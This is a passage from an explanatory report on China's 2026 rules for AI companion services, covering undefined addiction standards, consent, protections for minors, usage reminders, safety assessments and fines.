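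The rules leave important terms undefined. Zhang Linghan, a specialist in AI law, told Feng (2026), in *拟人化互动服务之变*, that no quantified standard exists for deciding whether an AI is inducing addiction. Some companies responded by withdrawing features. Quartz (2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were winding down tools for creating personalised companions in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen. Zhang thinks platforms found it too hard to check every user-made character. The rules may therefore have weakened one of the safeguards that researchers recommend, users' ability to adjust an AI's personality.

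Chinese rules on companion services deal more with consent to the use of data than with consent to psychological effects. Providers need separate consent to train a model on sensitive personal information from users' chats. Zhang Li, a law professor interviewed in Legal Daily's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), argues that buying or activating a companion robot does not amount to blanket, permanent consent to the use of personal information. The rules don't require similar consent for effects on an adult's personality. They go further for minors, banning virtual partners and relatives and requiring a parent's or guardian's consent for children under 14 to use other emotional AI services.

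Enforcement may also miss slow changes. Providers must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, so Tom's hour each evening would not trigger a reminder. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must send regulators a safety assessment, which covers matters such as users' ages, how long they use the service and how the provider handles emergencies. The assessment does not have to measure how users have changed since signing up. The largest fine under the measures is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000.
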